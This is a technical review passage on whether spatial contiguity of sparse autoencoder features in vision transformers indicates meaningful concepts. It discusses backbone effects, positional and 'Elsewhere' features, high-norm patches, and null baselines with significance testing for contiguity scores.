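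Their abstract does not give the share for spatial coherence. Five of the seven metrics are above 60%, and reconstruction error must be one of the other two, so spatial coherence is either one of the five or the remaining metric. A share above 60% is more likely, because one of the five backbones scored at chance on spatial structure and the other four scored well above it.

That same pattern makes a high share easy to over-interpret. Suppose the SAEs from each of four backbones average 0.5, those from the fifth average 0, and scores within each backbone have a standard deviation of 0.1. The backbone then explains 80% of the variance. Without the fifth backbone, it explains almost none. A large share for spatial coherence could mean that all five backbones differ, or that one is unusual.

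The backbone's share of the variance also depends on how much the compared backbones and SAEs differ. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies a similar analysis to SAEs for language models, comparing four variants of one SAE design, each trained from three random starting points. The choice of variant accounts for less than 10% of the variance on 15 of 34 metrics, as expected when the variants are similar. Five backbones from four paradigms differ much more, so thekind of backbone can explain more of the variance. A study with similar backbones and very different SAEs would find a smaller share for the backbone.

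*SPG* (2026) points the same way as *ViSAEBench*. It uses SAE features to find defects in photographs of manufactured objects, and repeats the procedure with four backbones. In one of its two settings, the backbones are about equally good at detecting whether an image contains a defect, with scores of roughly 80 to 83, but the resulting maps differ more in how well they locate the defect. On a measure of how well the marked area covers each defect, DINOv3 scores 89.1 and SigLIP, a model trained on images with captions, scores 81.8. This measures localisation rather than contiguity.

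Gohil and colleagues also found two disagreements among their metrics. Across backbones, reconstruction error and the preservation of downstream tasks diverged, with a rank correlation of −0.70. This counts as disagreement only if better performance moves both scores in the same direction, since an error normally falls as quality rises. Monosemanticity, the degree to which a feature responds to one kind of thing, did not predict how well the features support fine-grained classification. Chiaburu and colleagues found similar disagreement with DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. The usual SAE metrics correlated neither with one another nor with a score for how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a verbal explanation. They did not include a spatial metric, but their result is a reason not to assume that spatial coherence tracks the others.

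### Why Masked Autoencoder features scored at chance

The backbone that scored at chance was a Masked Autoencoder (MAE), an image model that learns by filling in missing patches and is not itself a sparse autoencoder. In every configuration Gohil and colleagues tested, SAEs trained on MAE activations showed no spatial structure beyond chance, while those trained on the other four backbones had strongly structured features.

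This is good evidence that the backbone influences contiguity, and it also complicates the sceptical view. All five backbones processed equally smooth ImageNet photographs. If that smoothness were enough to produce contiguous features, the MAE features would have been contiguous too. So the backbone can evidently remove the image's contribution as well as add to it.

The abstract of *ViSAEBench* does not explain the MAE result. One conjecture is that it comes from the training task. According to *Masked Swingers* (2026), MAE drops a random subset of patches and is trained to predict only their pixels. The method first normalises each target patch by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes the patch's overall brightness and contrast. Neighbouring patches often share these properties, while the fine detail that remains is more likely to differ between them.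 Training on such targets may therefore do less to make neighbouring vectors similar. One could test this by training two MAEs, with and without the normalisation, and comparing tr(C₁)/tr(C₀).

The white-noise experiments are hard to reconcile with the MAE result. Lin and colleagues measured how much of a backbone's response stays the same from one noise image to the next, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). MAE Base scored 0.67, close to DINOv2's 0.75 and far above DINO's 0.20 and 0.24. MAE therefore adds a strong fixed pattern of its own. If that pattern is smooth, SAE features should reflect it and score above chance.

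Both findings could be true for several reasons. The 0.67 measures whether a pattern recurs, and a pattern can recur on every image yet vary sharply between neighboring patches. Keys in the last layer may differ from the activations that Gohil and colleagues used. The fixed pattern might also account for little of the variance on real photographs, or the chance level in *ViSAEBench* might already include it. Applying one score to both kinds of activation would resolve much of this uncertainty.

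The MAE result is only about contiguity and doesn't show that MAE features are meaningless. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) plots the patch vectors of a Base-size MAE in two dimensions and finds that even individual patches separate by ImageNet class. It also reports that attention in this model covers long distances from the first layer onwards, averaging about 80 to 120 pixels in all heads. Information about what an image contains could therefore spread to patches all over the image.

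Some spatial scores would not detect information spread in this way. Suppose a feature for "dog" has the value 5 at every patch of a dog photograph and 0 in all other photographs, plus a little independent noise at each patch. The feature identifies dogs almost perfectly. But Moran's I subtracts the mean of each map, which leaves only the noise in the dog photograph, so the score is close to zero.

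A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that any single SAE feature isolates a concept, because it shows only that the vectors contain class information. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) also describes both MAE and DINOv2 as having strong semantic structure. But it offers this to explain why image generators train about equally fast on the two, and the generator that used DINOv2 produced better images. Checking each feature of the released MAE-trained SAEs against annotated concepts would provide more direct evidence.

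### Inherited structure can still follow objects

Defenders of spatial coherence can accept most of this argument and still object to its conclusion. An SAE is meant to describe the backbone. If the backbone gives similar vectors to all the patches of a dog, a feature that covers the dog inherits its contiguity from the backbone, but it also captures something real about how the backbone represents dogs. Mencattini and colleagues argue along these lines, citing earlier work in which the features of self-supervised vision transformers organise around object regions. They want SAEs to preserve more of that structure.

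Object discovery results give this reply some support. In the version that Lin and colleagues use, a program compares the keys of all patches in an image, splits the patches into two groups by similarity, and draws a box around the group it selects as the object. It uses no labels and is not trained for the task. A box counts as correct if its overlap with an annotated object is at least half of the area the two cover together. With the Base size of DINO, the program succeeds on 68.7% of images in VOC07, a standard collection of annotated photographs. Groups of similar patches in this backbone often correspond to objects, so a feature that inherits its regions from them has a fair chance of covering an object too.

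The success rate is only 47.7% with DINOv2 and 42.5% with DINOv3, although both are stronger backbones on many other tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the directions that form patterns on white noise. When they scaled those directions down to the variance level of the rest, the rates rose to 65.4% and 68.1%. The keys therefore still contained information about objects, along with a pattern unrelated to them. A spatial coherence score doesn't distinguish between the two, because it rises whether a map follows a dog or one of the smooth waves that DINOv3 produces from noise.

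Even when a backbone groups patches by object, it may not encode what the object is. In *What matters for Representation Alignment*, Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) compared 27 image encoders to find which help most in training image generators. They measured spatial structure as the average similarity between nearby patches minus the average similarity between distant ones, and information about image content by how well a simple classifier could identify ImageNet classes from the patch vectors. SAM2, a model for outlining objects, has better spatial structure than a much larger encoder called PE-Core-G, but its classification accuracy is about 24%, compared with 82.8% for PE-Core-G. SAM2's vectors may well encode other kinds of meaning, such as parts or materials, but good spatial structure in a backbone does not guarantee that a feature can distinguish one class of object from another.

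Singh and colleagues also changed the two properties within a single backbone, DINOv2, by adding a multiple of its class token to every patch vector. As they increased the multiple, classification accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, while the contrast between related and unrelated patches fell. Before the sparsity rule is applied, adding the same vector to every patch only shifts a feature's map by a constant, so Moran's I would not have changed if they had computed it on that map.

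## The case that contiguity and meaning are separate properties

A feature can inherit information about objects from its backbone without representing one thing, and a feature that does represent one thing can have scattered activation maps. If both are true, contiguity and meaning are separate properties, and a score for one can't replace a test of the other. Most of the evidence comes from individual features that researchers have examined closely, many of them in CLIP and DINOv2.

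### Four combinations

| | One concept in the pictures | No single concept in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Contiguous maps** | A CLIP feature for human faces | A feature active in the same one or two rows of the grid in every image |
| **Scattered maps** | A CLIP feature for "three" | No well-documented example |

Both CLIP features come from layer 22 of 24. Han and colleagues present the face feature as a typical localised case, with its active patches on the faces. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, describe the "three" feature, whose strongest patches fall in seemingly arbitrary places. They traced its activation back to the input and found three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Three pictures are weak evidence for such an abstract name, though it is hard to think of a simpler one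 that fits them all.

Scattered features with no meaning are probably common, but researchers seldom publish maps they can't interpret. Lim and colleagues found rare, weak features that they could not interpret. These may be examples, but Lim and colleagues did not score how the features' patches were arranged. The MAE features that Gohil and colleagues scored at chance would also be examples if they turned out to have no meaning.

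### Features tied to grid positions

The best-documented contiguous features that don't represent a concept respond to a patch's position. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 3,840 features on the vectors after the first two of the twelve layers in four Base-size vision transformers that use position embeddings. For each of the 196 grid positions, they picked the feature most selective for its row and the one most selective for its column. This gave only 18 to 24 distinct features in each model. The model they studied most closely had ten row features and ten column features. Nine of each covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands covered the grid in order.

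Setting these 20 features to zero removed most of the information about position. The accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts a patch's exact position from its vector fell from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random features left it at 99.1%. Mannes and colleagues also swapped the features' activations between patches. Using activations from the same grid position in another image lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Using activations from a different position in the same image lowered it by a further 24 to 31 points in the three models they could test. The swaps show that the model depends on the position these features encode and hardly at all on which image they come from.

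Such a feature can score well on contiguity. If it has equal values across two full interior rows of a 14 by 14 grid and zeros elsewhere, its Moran's I is 0.72, close to the 0.74 of the solid block on the larger grid. Its largest component contains all its active patches. The upper rows of photographs often show sky, so someone naming the feature from a few maps could easily call it "sky".

A feature that activates on the second row from the top forms a neat band, which stays in the same place whatever the picture shows. Its shape therefore gives no evidence that the feature responds to image content. Such features are not noise, and "second row from the top" is a nameable concept that the model evidently uses, but it describes a position in the image rather than anything depicted there. A control that keeps the patch positions and removes the image content, like the one in the benchmark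 *Sparse Groundings*, would show that the feature depends on position.

Band features may be specific to backbones with position embeddings. Newer models such as DINOv3 use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer by angles that depend on each patch's row and column. Mannes and colleagues found no comparable features in four rotary models. They measured selectivity as a feature's mean activation in its most active row or column, divided by its mean over the grid. The positional features averaged between 5.2 and 9.8 across models, while the most selective features in the rotary models reached at most 3.4. They caution that SAEs are less reliable on rotary models, so some positional features could have gone undetected. Lin and colleagues found that DINOv3 produced smooth waves from white noise, so a backbone without band features can still add its own spatial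 patterns.

Position matters in later layers too, though in a different form. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the Base size of DINOv2. For each feature, they averaged the activation at every position over 1.4 million images, which gives the feature's footprint. They then computed the footprint's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total average activation that falls at position i. A feature equally active at all 256 patches has an entropy of 8 bits, and one confined to two rows of 16 has at most 5. Most features were spread fairly evenly, but some were active mainly on the left or at the bottom. Another three were weakly active almost everywhere and carried information about position.

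Fel and colleagues do not count the features that favour one region, but they offer several explanations for them, including leftover position information and biases in the training photographs. The second is a problem for the method. Grass is usually near the bottom of a picture, so a good grass feature would also have an uneven footprint. Separating the two explanations requires an intervention, such as moving the grass to the top of the picture.

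There is less evidence for features tied to the image centre. Joseph and colleagues suggest that CLIP has more active features at central patches because the centre contains more information. But a higher count doesn't show that any feature responds to the centre itself, and it could arise because people tend to put their subjects in the middle of photographs.

### A neat region with different contents

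Other features could cover a contiguous region in every image but a different kind of thing in each, such as a dog, a lake or a brick wall. There seems to be no well-documented example of such a feature. The closest case is the DINOv2 feature that Stevens and colleagues considered for Brazilian imagery. It also responded to lamps, but they did not score the shape of its maps.

Such features would be hard to find with a score computed within single images. A score of this kind has the form

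S = (1/n) × Σ s(zᵗ), over images t = 1 to n,

where zᵗ is the feature's map on image t and s is Moran's I, the component share or any similar function. Take a feature that covers the grass in 100 photographs. Now imagine another feature with exactly the same 100 maps, but on 100 different photographs in which the covered regions contain a dog, a lake, a wall and so on. The function s depends only on the map, so every term in the sum is the same for both features. Replacing the mean with a median or a weighted average doesn't help.

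Region coherence can't tell the two features apart either, because it ignores the names of the annotated regions. A score that distinguishes them has to compare the contents of the regions across images, as measures of cross-image consistency do.

Some evidence suggests that features can become more spatially coherent without matching classes better. Mencattini and colleagues compared versions of their SAE with and without convolution, which combines information from neighbouring patches. With convolution, region coherence (how well features agree with region outlines) rose by a median of 2.23 points, while normalised F1 (how well the best single feature matches a class's annotated mask, relative to a simple trained classifier) fell by 0.34 points. The fall in F1 was small, and the version with convolution still had the higher F1 in 43% of the comparisons.

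It can also be hard to decide whether the contents really differ. Fel and colleagues describe features that follow the edges of animal ears, towers and the spines of sea urchins. Someone comparing the objects would find no common theme, but the patches may simply have in common that they lie on the edge of something.

### Meaning without a compact region

Edge features can also be meaningful but score poorly on contiguity. Fel and colleagues found them by training a simple classifier to label the regions in ADE20K photographs and ranking the SAE features by their contribution. The top 50 were all active along contours or boundaries. An edge feature that exactly follows the outline of an 8 by 8 region has a Moran's I of 0.46, compared with 0.87 for a feature that fills the region. Both have a perfect largest-component share, but an edge feature active only on a rabbit's two ears would score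 lower on that measure too.

Small repeated objects cause a more extreme problem. If a distant building has twelve windows, each one patch in size and none touching another, a feature that marks exactly those windows would produce a map of twelve isolated patches, with a Moran's I of −0.06. The feature is not fragmented in any useful sense, because the windows themselves are separate.

The opposite extreme is a feature that is active over the whole image because of one object. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* shows a last-layer backbone feature that responds to shopping carts and is about equally active across the picture. The same study applied the model's final classifier to single patches instead of the class token. The classifier was correct 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the normal model, so nearly every patch in that layer carries information about the whole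 image. Moran's I would measure only the small variations around the shopping-cart feature's average value.

### "Elsewhere" features

Fel and colleagues also found features, which they call "Elsewhere" concepts, that are active almost everywhere except on the object they depend on. For several ImageNet classes, such a feature is among the three that contribute most to recognising the class. In their example images of a rabbit, a fox and a cat, the feature is active in the surroundings and suppressed on the animal. It stops being active when the animal is removed, so it isn't an ordinary background feature.

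To establish this, they used a masking method called RISE. It hides random parts of the image, runs the backbone and the SAE on what remains, and records the feature's activation. The importance of patch i is the average activation over the runs in which it was visible:

importance of i = E[ f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1 ]

Here x is the image, m is a random mask of ones and zeros, x ⊙ m is the masked image, and f gives the feature's activation. If the feature depends on the rabbit, its average activation will be higher in runs where the rabbit's patches are visible. Fel and colleagues used 8,000 runs for each explanation. The animal was consistently the most important region, although the feature was active elsewhere.

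This is good evidence that the animal affects the feature, but weaker evidence for their interpretation that the feature means "the object exists, but this patch is not part of it". They call the causal evidence "suggestive" and mention that the backbone may instead be spreading evidence for "rabbit" over background patches. In that case the feature would mean something closer to "rabbit nearby", which also fits the masking results.

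"Elsewhere" features can have contiguous maps. The surroundings of an object in the middle of a photograph, for example, form one connected piece. Swapping the active and inactive patches doesn't change Moran's I, because it only flips the sign of each deviation from the mean. A feature that covers everything except the 3 by 4 block therefore scores 0.74, the same as one that covers the block. Even a highly contiguous map can lead people to name a feature after the lawn when it depends on the rabbit.

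### Tracing an activation to its cause

An "Elsewhere" feature is an extreme case of a more general problem, which Han and colleagues address with a method called Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE). For a given feature and image, it works as follows:

1. Find the patch where the feature is most active, and treat its activation value as the quantity to explain.
2. Pass this value backwards through the SAE's encoder and then through the layers of the backbone. At each step, divide it among the inputs according to how much each contributed.
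3. Add up what arrives at each patch of the original image.

AttnLRP, an attribution method designed for transformers, divides the activation among the patches that produced it. The resulting map is called the effective receptive field. AttnLRP follows the attention weights, so if a floor patch got most of its information from some pills across the room, most of the activation is attributed to the pills.

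The method can also correct a feature's name when the feature is active in roughly the right place. One CLIP feature appeared to respond to open mouths. Its effective receptive field also included the eyes and nose, and Han and colleagues concluded that it responds to a roaring face.

They summarised each run of the insertion test described earlier by the area under the curve of activation against the number of patches inserted, which is larger when the activation returns early. On this measure, AttnLRP beat ranking by activation and three other ways of assigning importance: Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients. They chart the areas without giving the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. In their follow-up on the same kind of CLIP model, Kim and colleagues say more cautiously that CaFE "generally" outperforms activation ranking.

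The insertion test shows which patches are enough to restore the activation, but not whether the feature needs them, since other patches might also be enough. The test also uses mostly blank pictures, which are unlike anything the backbone saw in training. However, Fel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method and backbone, which makes it less likely that the mismatch between location and cause comes from one attribution technique.

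### High-norm patches and registers

Some misplaced peaks may come from high-norm patches, the unusually long vectors that some backbones produce in plain background regions. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* reports that about 2% of patches in DINOv2 are high-norm, which is roughly five in a 16 by 16 grid.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), a classifier given only one high-norm patch identified the image's class much more accurately than one given a normal patch. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), which uses SAEs to separate local from image-level information in CLIP, summarises the other finding, that a patch's position and pixels were harder to recover from high-norm patches than from normal ones. The backbone seems to discard the local content of high-norm patches and use them to store information about the whole image.

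An SAE feature that is active at a high-norm patch may correctly describe the image but mark the wrong location. The patch's high norm makes this worse, because a very long vector can strongly activate a feature even if the two are only slightly aligned.

One such peak can distort some contiguity scores. Adding one isolated background patch of strength 10 to the 3 by 4 block of strength 1 lowers Moran's I from 0.74 to 0.06. An activation threshold at half the map's maximum then removes the block and leaves only the background patch, which gives a perfect largest-component share of 1. Under TopK, high-norm patches can also leave holes in a feature's map if features for image-level information take up all k places.

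It is unclear how often this happens in trained SAEs. The most detailed evidence on how such outliers affect SAEs comes from language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that when one direction dominates the activations, each training run reconstructs it from a different set of features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in the worst-affected models had no counterpart in another run. If the same happens in image models, some features would be active mostly on high-norm patches and have no stable meaning. They would be candidates for the empty cell in the table of combinations, but testing this would require training several SAEs on the same image model.

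The usual remedy is to add registers to the backbone, which hold this information instead and have no position on the grid. The original method trains the backbone with registers from the start. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons determine where the high-norm patches appear, and that registers can be added to a trained model without retraining it.

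It isn't settled which models need registers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the original findings, including the claim that high-norm patches arise in models with more than 300 million parameters. DINOv2 Base has only about 86 million, yet a single direction dominates its patch vectors, and registers largely remove that dominance. Size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

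Registers don't solve the whole problem, because Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features in a DINOv2 model that already had four registers. The CLIP model that Han and colleagues studied had none. Their "Despair" feature peaks on a patch of background floor, where one would expect a high-norm patch. Measuring the length of the vector at that peak would be an easy way to check whether it is one.

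Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that are active only on registers. Many of them seem to describe the whole picture, such as its lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. These features may be meaningful, but they have no map for a spatial score to measure. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) raises the related concern that if the model keeps image-level information in registers, that information may no longer align with the patch vectors, which would make it harder to find what it refers to in the picture.

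### How common these features are

People who rely on activation maps can reply that these are all exceptions. The available counts partly support this, but they cover different kinds of feature in different backbones.

| Kind of feature | Backbone | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to a band of rows or columns | Four models with position embeddings, after two layers | 18 to 24 of 3,840 |
| Strongest away from its evidence | CLIP, layer 22 of 24 | About 14 of the first 100 |
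| Active only on registers | DINOv2 with registers | Hundreds of 32,000 |
| "Elsewhere" and edge features | DINOv2 with registers | Not counted |

The CLIP figure is the highest that Han and colleagues found in any layer. The few non-local features before layer 9 were all active on the class token, which has no position, so Han and colleagues found no patch feature with a misplaced peak in those layers. This agrees with the test in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, where the backbone's own features stayed local in every layer except the last.

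The 14% figure is rough. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, the true share could be from about 8% to 22%, and the sample probably wasn't random. Han and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested portions of the dictionary to work on their own, so the first features tend to be the most general. General features could be more or less local than the rest. The figure also leaves out positional and edge features, because these can peak exactly where their evidence is.

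A few features can produce a large share of the maps people look at. Every patch has a row and a column, so the 20 or so positional features that Mannes and colleagues found are probably active in every image. If each of the other 3,820 features were active in 2% of images, an average image would have about 76 non-blank maps from those features and 20 from the positional ones. The positional features, which are 0.5% of the dictionary, would then produce 21% of the non-blank maps. Averaging a contiguity score over maps would therefore give positional features much more weight than averaging it over features.

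## What counts as chance

Whether a feature's Moran's I is above chance depends on the baseline. A feature that covers two full rows of the grid, whatever the picture shows, has a Moran's I of about 0.72. That is far above the score of about zero for a random layout of the same values, but it is the same score the feature would get on a blank image.

Researchers define chance by choosing a null baseline. They remove the structure under test, keep everything else, and recompute the score. The table lists seven null baselines, roughly from weak to strong. A stronger null rules out more of the ordinary explanations for a high score.

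| Null baseline | Kept | Destroyed | What a higher score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | The map's values | Their positions | The values are not scattered at random |
| Shifted maps or smooth surrogates | The values and most of the smoothness | The match between map and picture | The map follows the picture better than an arbitrary blob would |
| Random directions | Images, backbone, number of active patches | The choice of direction | The feature is unusual among directions in this backbone |
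| Untrained autoencoder | Images, backbone, dictionary size, sparsity rule | All SAE training | Training the SAE raised the score |
| Frozen decoder | The same, plus a trained encoder | The learned decoder directions | Learning the directions raised the score |
| Untrained backbone | Images, architecture, SAE training | The backbone's learned weights | Pretraining raised the score |
| Blank image, same positions | Trained backbone and SAE, patch positions | The image content | The score depends on what the picture shows |

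The order of the nulls is a rule of thumb, because a stronger null does not necessarily score higher. The Masked Autoencoder features that scored at chance suggest that some kinds of pretraining may lower contiguity. If so, an untrained copy of that backbone could score higher than the trained one.

### Shuffled patches

The patch-shuffle null keeps all the values of a map and moves them to random grid positions. For a map of zeros and ones, the expected number of adjacent pairs follows from a short calculation. If k of n patches are active, the first patch of any neighbouring pair is active with probability k/n, and the second is then active with probability (k − 1)/(n − 1). If the grid has E neighbouring pairs,

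expected adjacent pairs = E × k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For 12 active patches placed at random on the 16 by 16 grid, the expected number of adjacent pairs is 480 × 12 × 11 / (256 × 255) = 0.97. The solid 3 by 4 block has 17. Only 364 of the roughly 10²⁰ ways to place 12 patches form such a block, so no realistic number of shuffles would produce one.

For 192 active patches, the same formula gives about 270 adjacent pairs, and the maximum is 356. A feature active on a random three quarters of the image thus gets 76% of the maximum pair count, while 12 random patches get 6%. The share in the largest component is even more misleading. On a large square grid, random patches merge into one dominant component once about 59% of them are active, so 192 shuffled patches would score close to 1. Moran's I avoids this problem because its expected value under shuffling is −1/(n − 1), or −0.004 on this grid,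 however many patches are active.

The shuffle null is easy to beat. A map whose active patches form six separate adjacent pairs is hardly contiguous, but it passes a strict test, because a Poisson approximation with a mean of 0.97 puts the probability of six or more adjacent pairs at about 1 in 2,000. Random directions also pass if neighbouring patch vectors are similar, as in the earlier illustration. Beating the shuffle null is therefore almost no evidence that the SAE learned anything.

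If the chance level in *ViSAEBench* is a patch shuffle, it is easy to beat. The Masked Autoencoder's failure to beat it would then be more surprising and informative than the success of the four backbones that did.

### Significance and effect size

Most scores have no simple formula for their spread under a null, so researchers estimate it by simulation:

1. Compute the feature's score on each image and average the results.
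2. Shuffle every map separately and compute the average again.
3. Repeat the second step m times, and count the b repeats that score at least as high as the real maps.

The empirical p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Adding one counts the real arrangement among the possible ones, so p is never zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.001.

An SAE has thousands of features, so some will pass a significance threshold by chance. If none of 3,072 features has spatial structure, a threshold of 0.001 still produces about three false positives. With 24,576 features it produces about 25. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of features. To keep the probability of any false positive below 5%, each of the 3,072 features needs a p-value of about 0.000016 or less, which takes at least 61,439 shuffles per feature.

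The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/3,072, and accepts all features up to that rank. Under its standard assumptions, false positives make up at most 5% of the accepted features on average. It needs fewer shuffles, but 999 can still be too few. With 999 shuffles, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure accepts either at least 62 features or none.

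A small p-value doesn't mean that a feature is very contiguous. Suppose a feature is active at exactly 12 patches in each of 1,000 images. Under shuffling, the number of adjacent pairs in one map has a standard deviation of 0.94, so the average over 1,000 maps has a standard error of only 0.03. If the feature averages 1.07 pairs and the average expected by chance is 0.97, it is more than three standard errors above chance, but its typical map would still look like scattered specks.

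The effect size has to be a separate number. One option is the distance from chance to the maximum that the feature covers:

effect size = (observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

The feature with 1.07 pairs scores 0.006 on this scale, and the solid block scores 1. Adding images makes the estimate more precise but doesn't push it upwards, whereas a p-value can shrink almost indefinitely.

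### Blobs as smooth as the real map

A blob is a fairer baseline than scattered specks. The simplest way to make one is to shift the whole map by a random number of rows and columns, wrapping it around at the edges of the grid. The shifted map keeps the feature's shape, except where an edge splits a region in two, but it no longer lines up with the picture.

Another method builds surrogates, which are artificial maps with the same autocorrelation as the real one. Randomly flipping the signs of the wave patterns that make up the map, except the constant one, moves the blobs but leaves the energy at every frequency unchanged. The resulting surrogates contain negative values and are no longer sparse. Replacing their values with the original map's values, matched by rank, fixes this but slightly changes the energy at each frequency.

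These nulls cannot test some contiguity scores. Graph frequency depends only on how much energy each wave has, so the real map and its sign-flipped surrogates have the same score. Moran's I differs only through effects at the edge of the grid. The nulls are useful for testing whether a map agrees with something else, such as an annotated mask of the grass. A large blob will overlap a large mask fairly often by chance, and comparing the real overlap with that of shifted maps or surrogates shows how much of it is due to chance.

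Benson and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their satellite SAEs, which represent land in square tiles 640 metres across. Three features appeared to correspond to types of vegetation. Of the 2,000 tiles where one of these features was strongest, 98% lay in a single tropical forest biome, almost seven times that biome's share of all tiles. For a stricter test, they assigned every forest tile to one of up to six features and checked how well the resulting groups matched maps of natural vegetation and biomes. For the null, they randomly divided the same tiles into compact groups of the same sizes 50 times.

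The features did not do significantly better than the random groups (p = 0.14 for vegetation and 0.31 for biomes). Climate and biome maps are so smooth that any compact division of the forest agrees with them fairly well, which makes a figure like 98% much less impressive than it sounds. With only 50 random divisions, however, the test could have missed a modest effect.

### Random directions and untrained autoencoders

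Unlike smooth surrogates, which match the autocorrelation of the feature being tested, random directions show how much contiguity the backbone gives to any feature. To use them as a null, one projects the patch vectors onto, say, 1,000 random directions, sets each threshold so that the random feature is active at as many patches as the real one, and ranks the real feature among them by contiguity. If it ranks near the middle, its contiguity comes from the image and the backbone.

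Two common ways to draw the directions can give different answers. One treats all directions as equally likely. The other draws them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which favours directions where the activations vary most. In DINOv2 Base without registers, one direction accounts for about 96% of the variance, so most directions drawn the second way would point nearly along it, and the null would consist of many near-copies of the same map.

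An untrained autoencoder adds a full dictionary of random directions and the SAE's rule for deciding which features are active. TopK keeps only the k largest activations at each patch, so it can leave holes in a random feature's map, just as it can in a trained feature's.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on CLIP in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They took trained SAEs from layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a Base-size model with 32-pixel patches, and built copies with the same architecture and random weights. They selected features from both kinds of SAE that were active less than 0.1% of the time, then looked at ImageNet pictures at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of each feature's activation. The lower percentiles are worth including because a feature can have ten convincing top images and still respond to many different things at lower activations.

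Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the distinction is "not always sharp". This result is a reason to be wary of galleries of top images, but it is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because they judged the pictures by eye and reported no scores or counts. The selection may also matter, since a random feature with a standard ReLU could be active on a large share of patches, which would make the rarely active ones an unusual minority. They did not measure contiguity either, so it is unknown how the maps of trained and random CLIP features compare. Contiguity would be a coarse test in this model anyway, because a standard 224-pixel image has only 49 patches.

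### A frozen decoder

The frozen-decoder baseline is harder to beat than an untrained SAE. Its decoder directions are random and fixed, but its encoder trains normally and learns which combination of them best reconstructs each vector. If a fully trained SAE scores no higher, its score does not come from its learned directions.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this mainly on language models. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, a fully trained BatchTopK SAE explained 85% of the variance and one with a frozen decoder explained 57%. But when they used the single best feature to predict a concept such as the sentiment of a text, the two SAEs had similar accuracies, 0.72 for the fully trained one and 0.69 for the frozen one. The frozen SAE was worse at editing one fact while leaving others alone, scoring 0.55 against 0.72.

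A looser version did match the trained SAE on editing, with a score of 0.73. In this version, each decoder direction can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues treat these directions as close to random, which is debatable. At a similarity of 0.8, 36% of a direction's squared length comes from training, so the null may contain some of the structure under test.

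Their tables also show that a small gap can be statistically significant when a larger one is not. In a later layer, a gap of 0.02 in fact editing between the trained and frozen-decoder SAEs was significant. A gap of 0.05 in concept prediction between the trained SAE and the looser version was not, because that score varied more across the three training runs. With three runs, a non-significant gap is poor evidence that two methods are equal.

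Only Benson and colleagues have directly tested spatial autocorrelation against a frozen decoder. They trained SAEs with 1,024 features, about 16 active per pixel, on two sets of satellite vectors, AlphaEarth and Tessera. AlphaEarth's encoder combines information from surrounding pixels. Tessera's encodes each pixel separately, so any spatial structure in its vectors must come from the land itself.

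| | Trained BatchTopK | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Median Moran's I, AlphaEarth | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Median Moran's I, Tessera | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Variance left unexplained, AlphaEarth | 2.7% | 22% |
| Variance left unexplained, Tessera | 8.4% | 47% |
| Features matching at most one concept group, AlphaEarth | 94% | 89% |
| Land classes that at least one feature matches, AlphaEarth | 140 of 159 | 129 of 159 |

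The difference of 0.01 in Moran's I is no larger than the variation between training runs. Two more frozen-decoder runs gave 0.21 and 0.23 on AlphaEarth, and 0.22 and 0.20 on Tessera. Median correlation lengths were also similar, at 23 km for the frozen decoder and 20 to 33 km for the three types of trained SAE. Training clearly improved the dictionary, cutting unexplained variance by a factor of eight on AlphaEarth and between five and six on Tessera, but Moran's I did not reflect this improvement.

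Benson and colleagues attribute most of the similarity to sparsity. In their count of concepts, a feature matches a group only if its activation separates that group well enough from everything else. A feature that is zero on most pixels can rarely do this, whether or not its direction is meaningful. Most features in both SAEs match no group, which makes them look specific. On AlphaEarth, more features matched at least one group with the frozen decoder (234) than with a trained Matryoshka SAE (136).

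Other scores did separate trained SAEs from those with frozen decoders. The trained SAE covered 140 land classes, the frozen decoder 129 and an untrained random dictionary 120, although each figure comes from a single run. A monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the satellite images are where a feature is strongly active, gave a clearer result. On AlphaEarth it averaged 0.467 for three trained BatchTopK SAEs and 0.437 for three frozen ones, and every trained run beat every frozen run. A feature that is equally active everywhere would score 0.262, so the frozen SAEs achieved about 85% of the trained SAEs' gain over that baseline without learning any decoder directions. Still, this score, which compares content across images, showed a benefit of training that Moran's I did not show.

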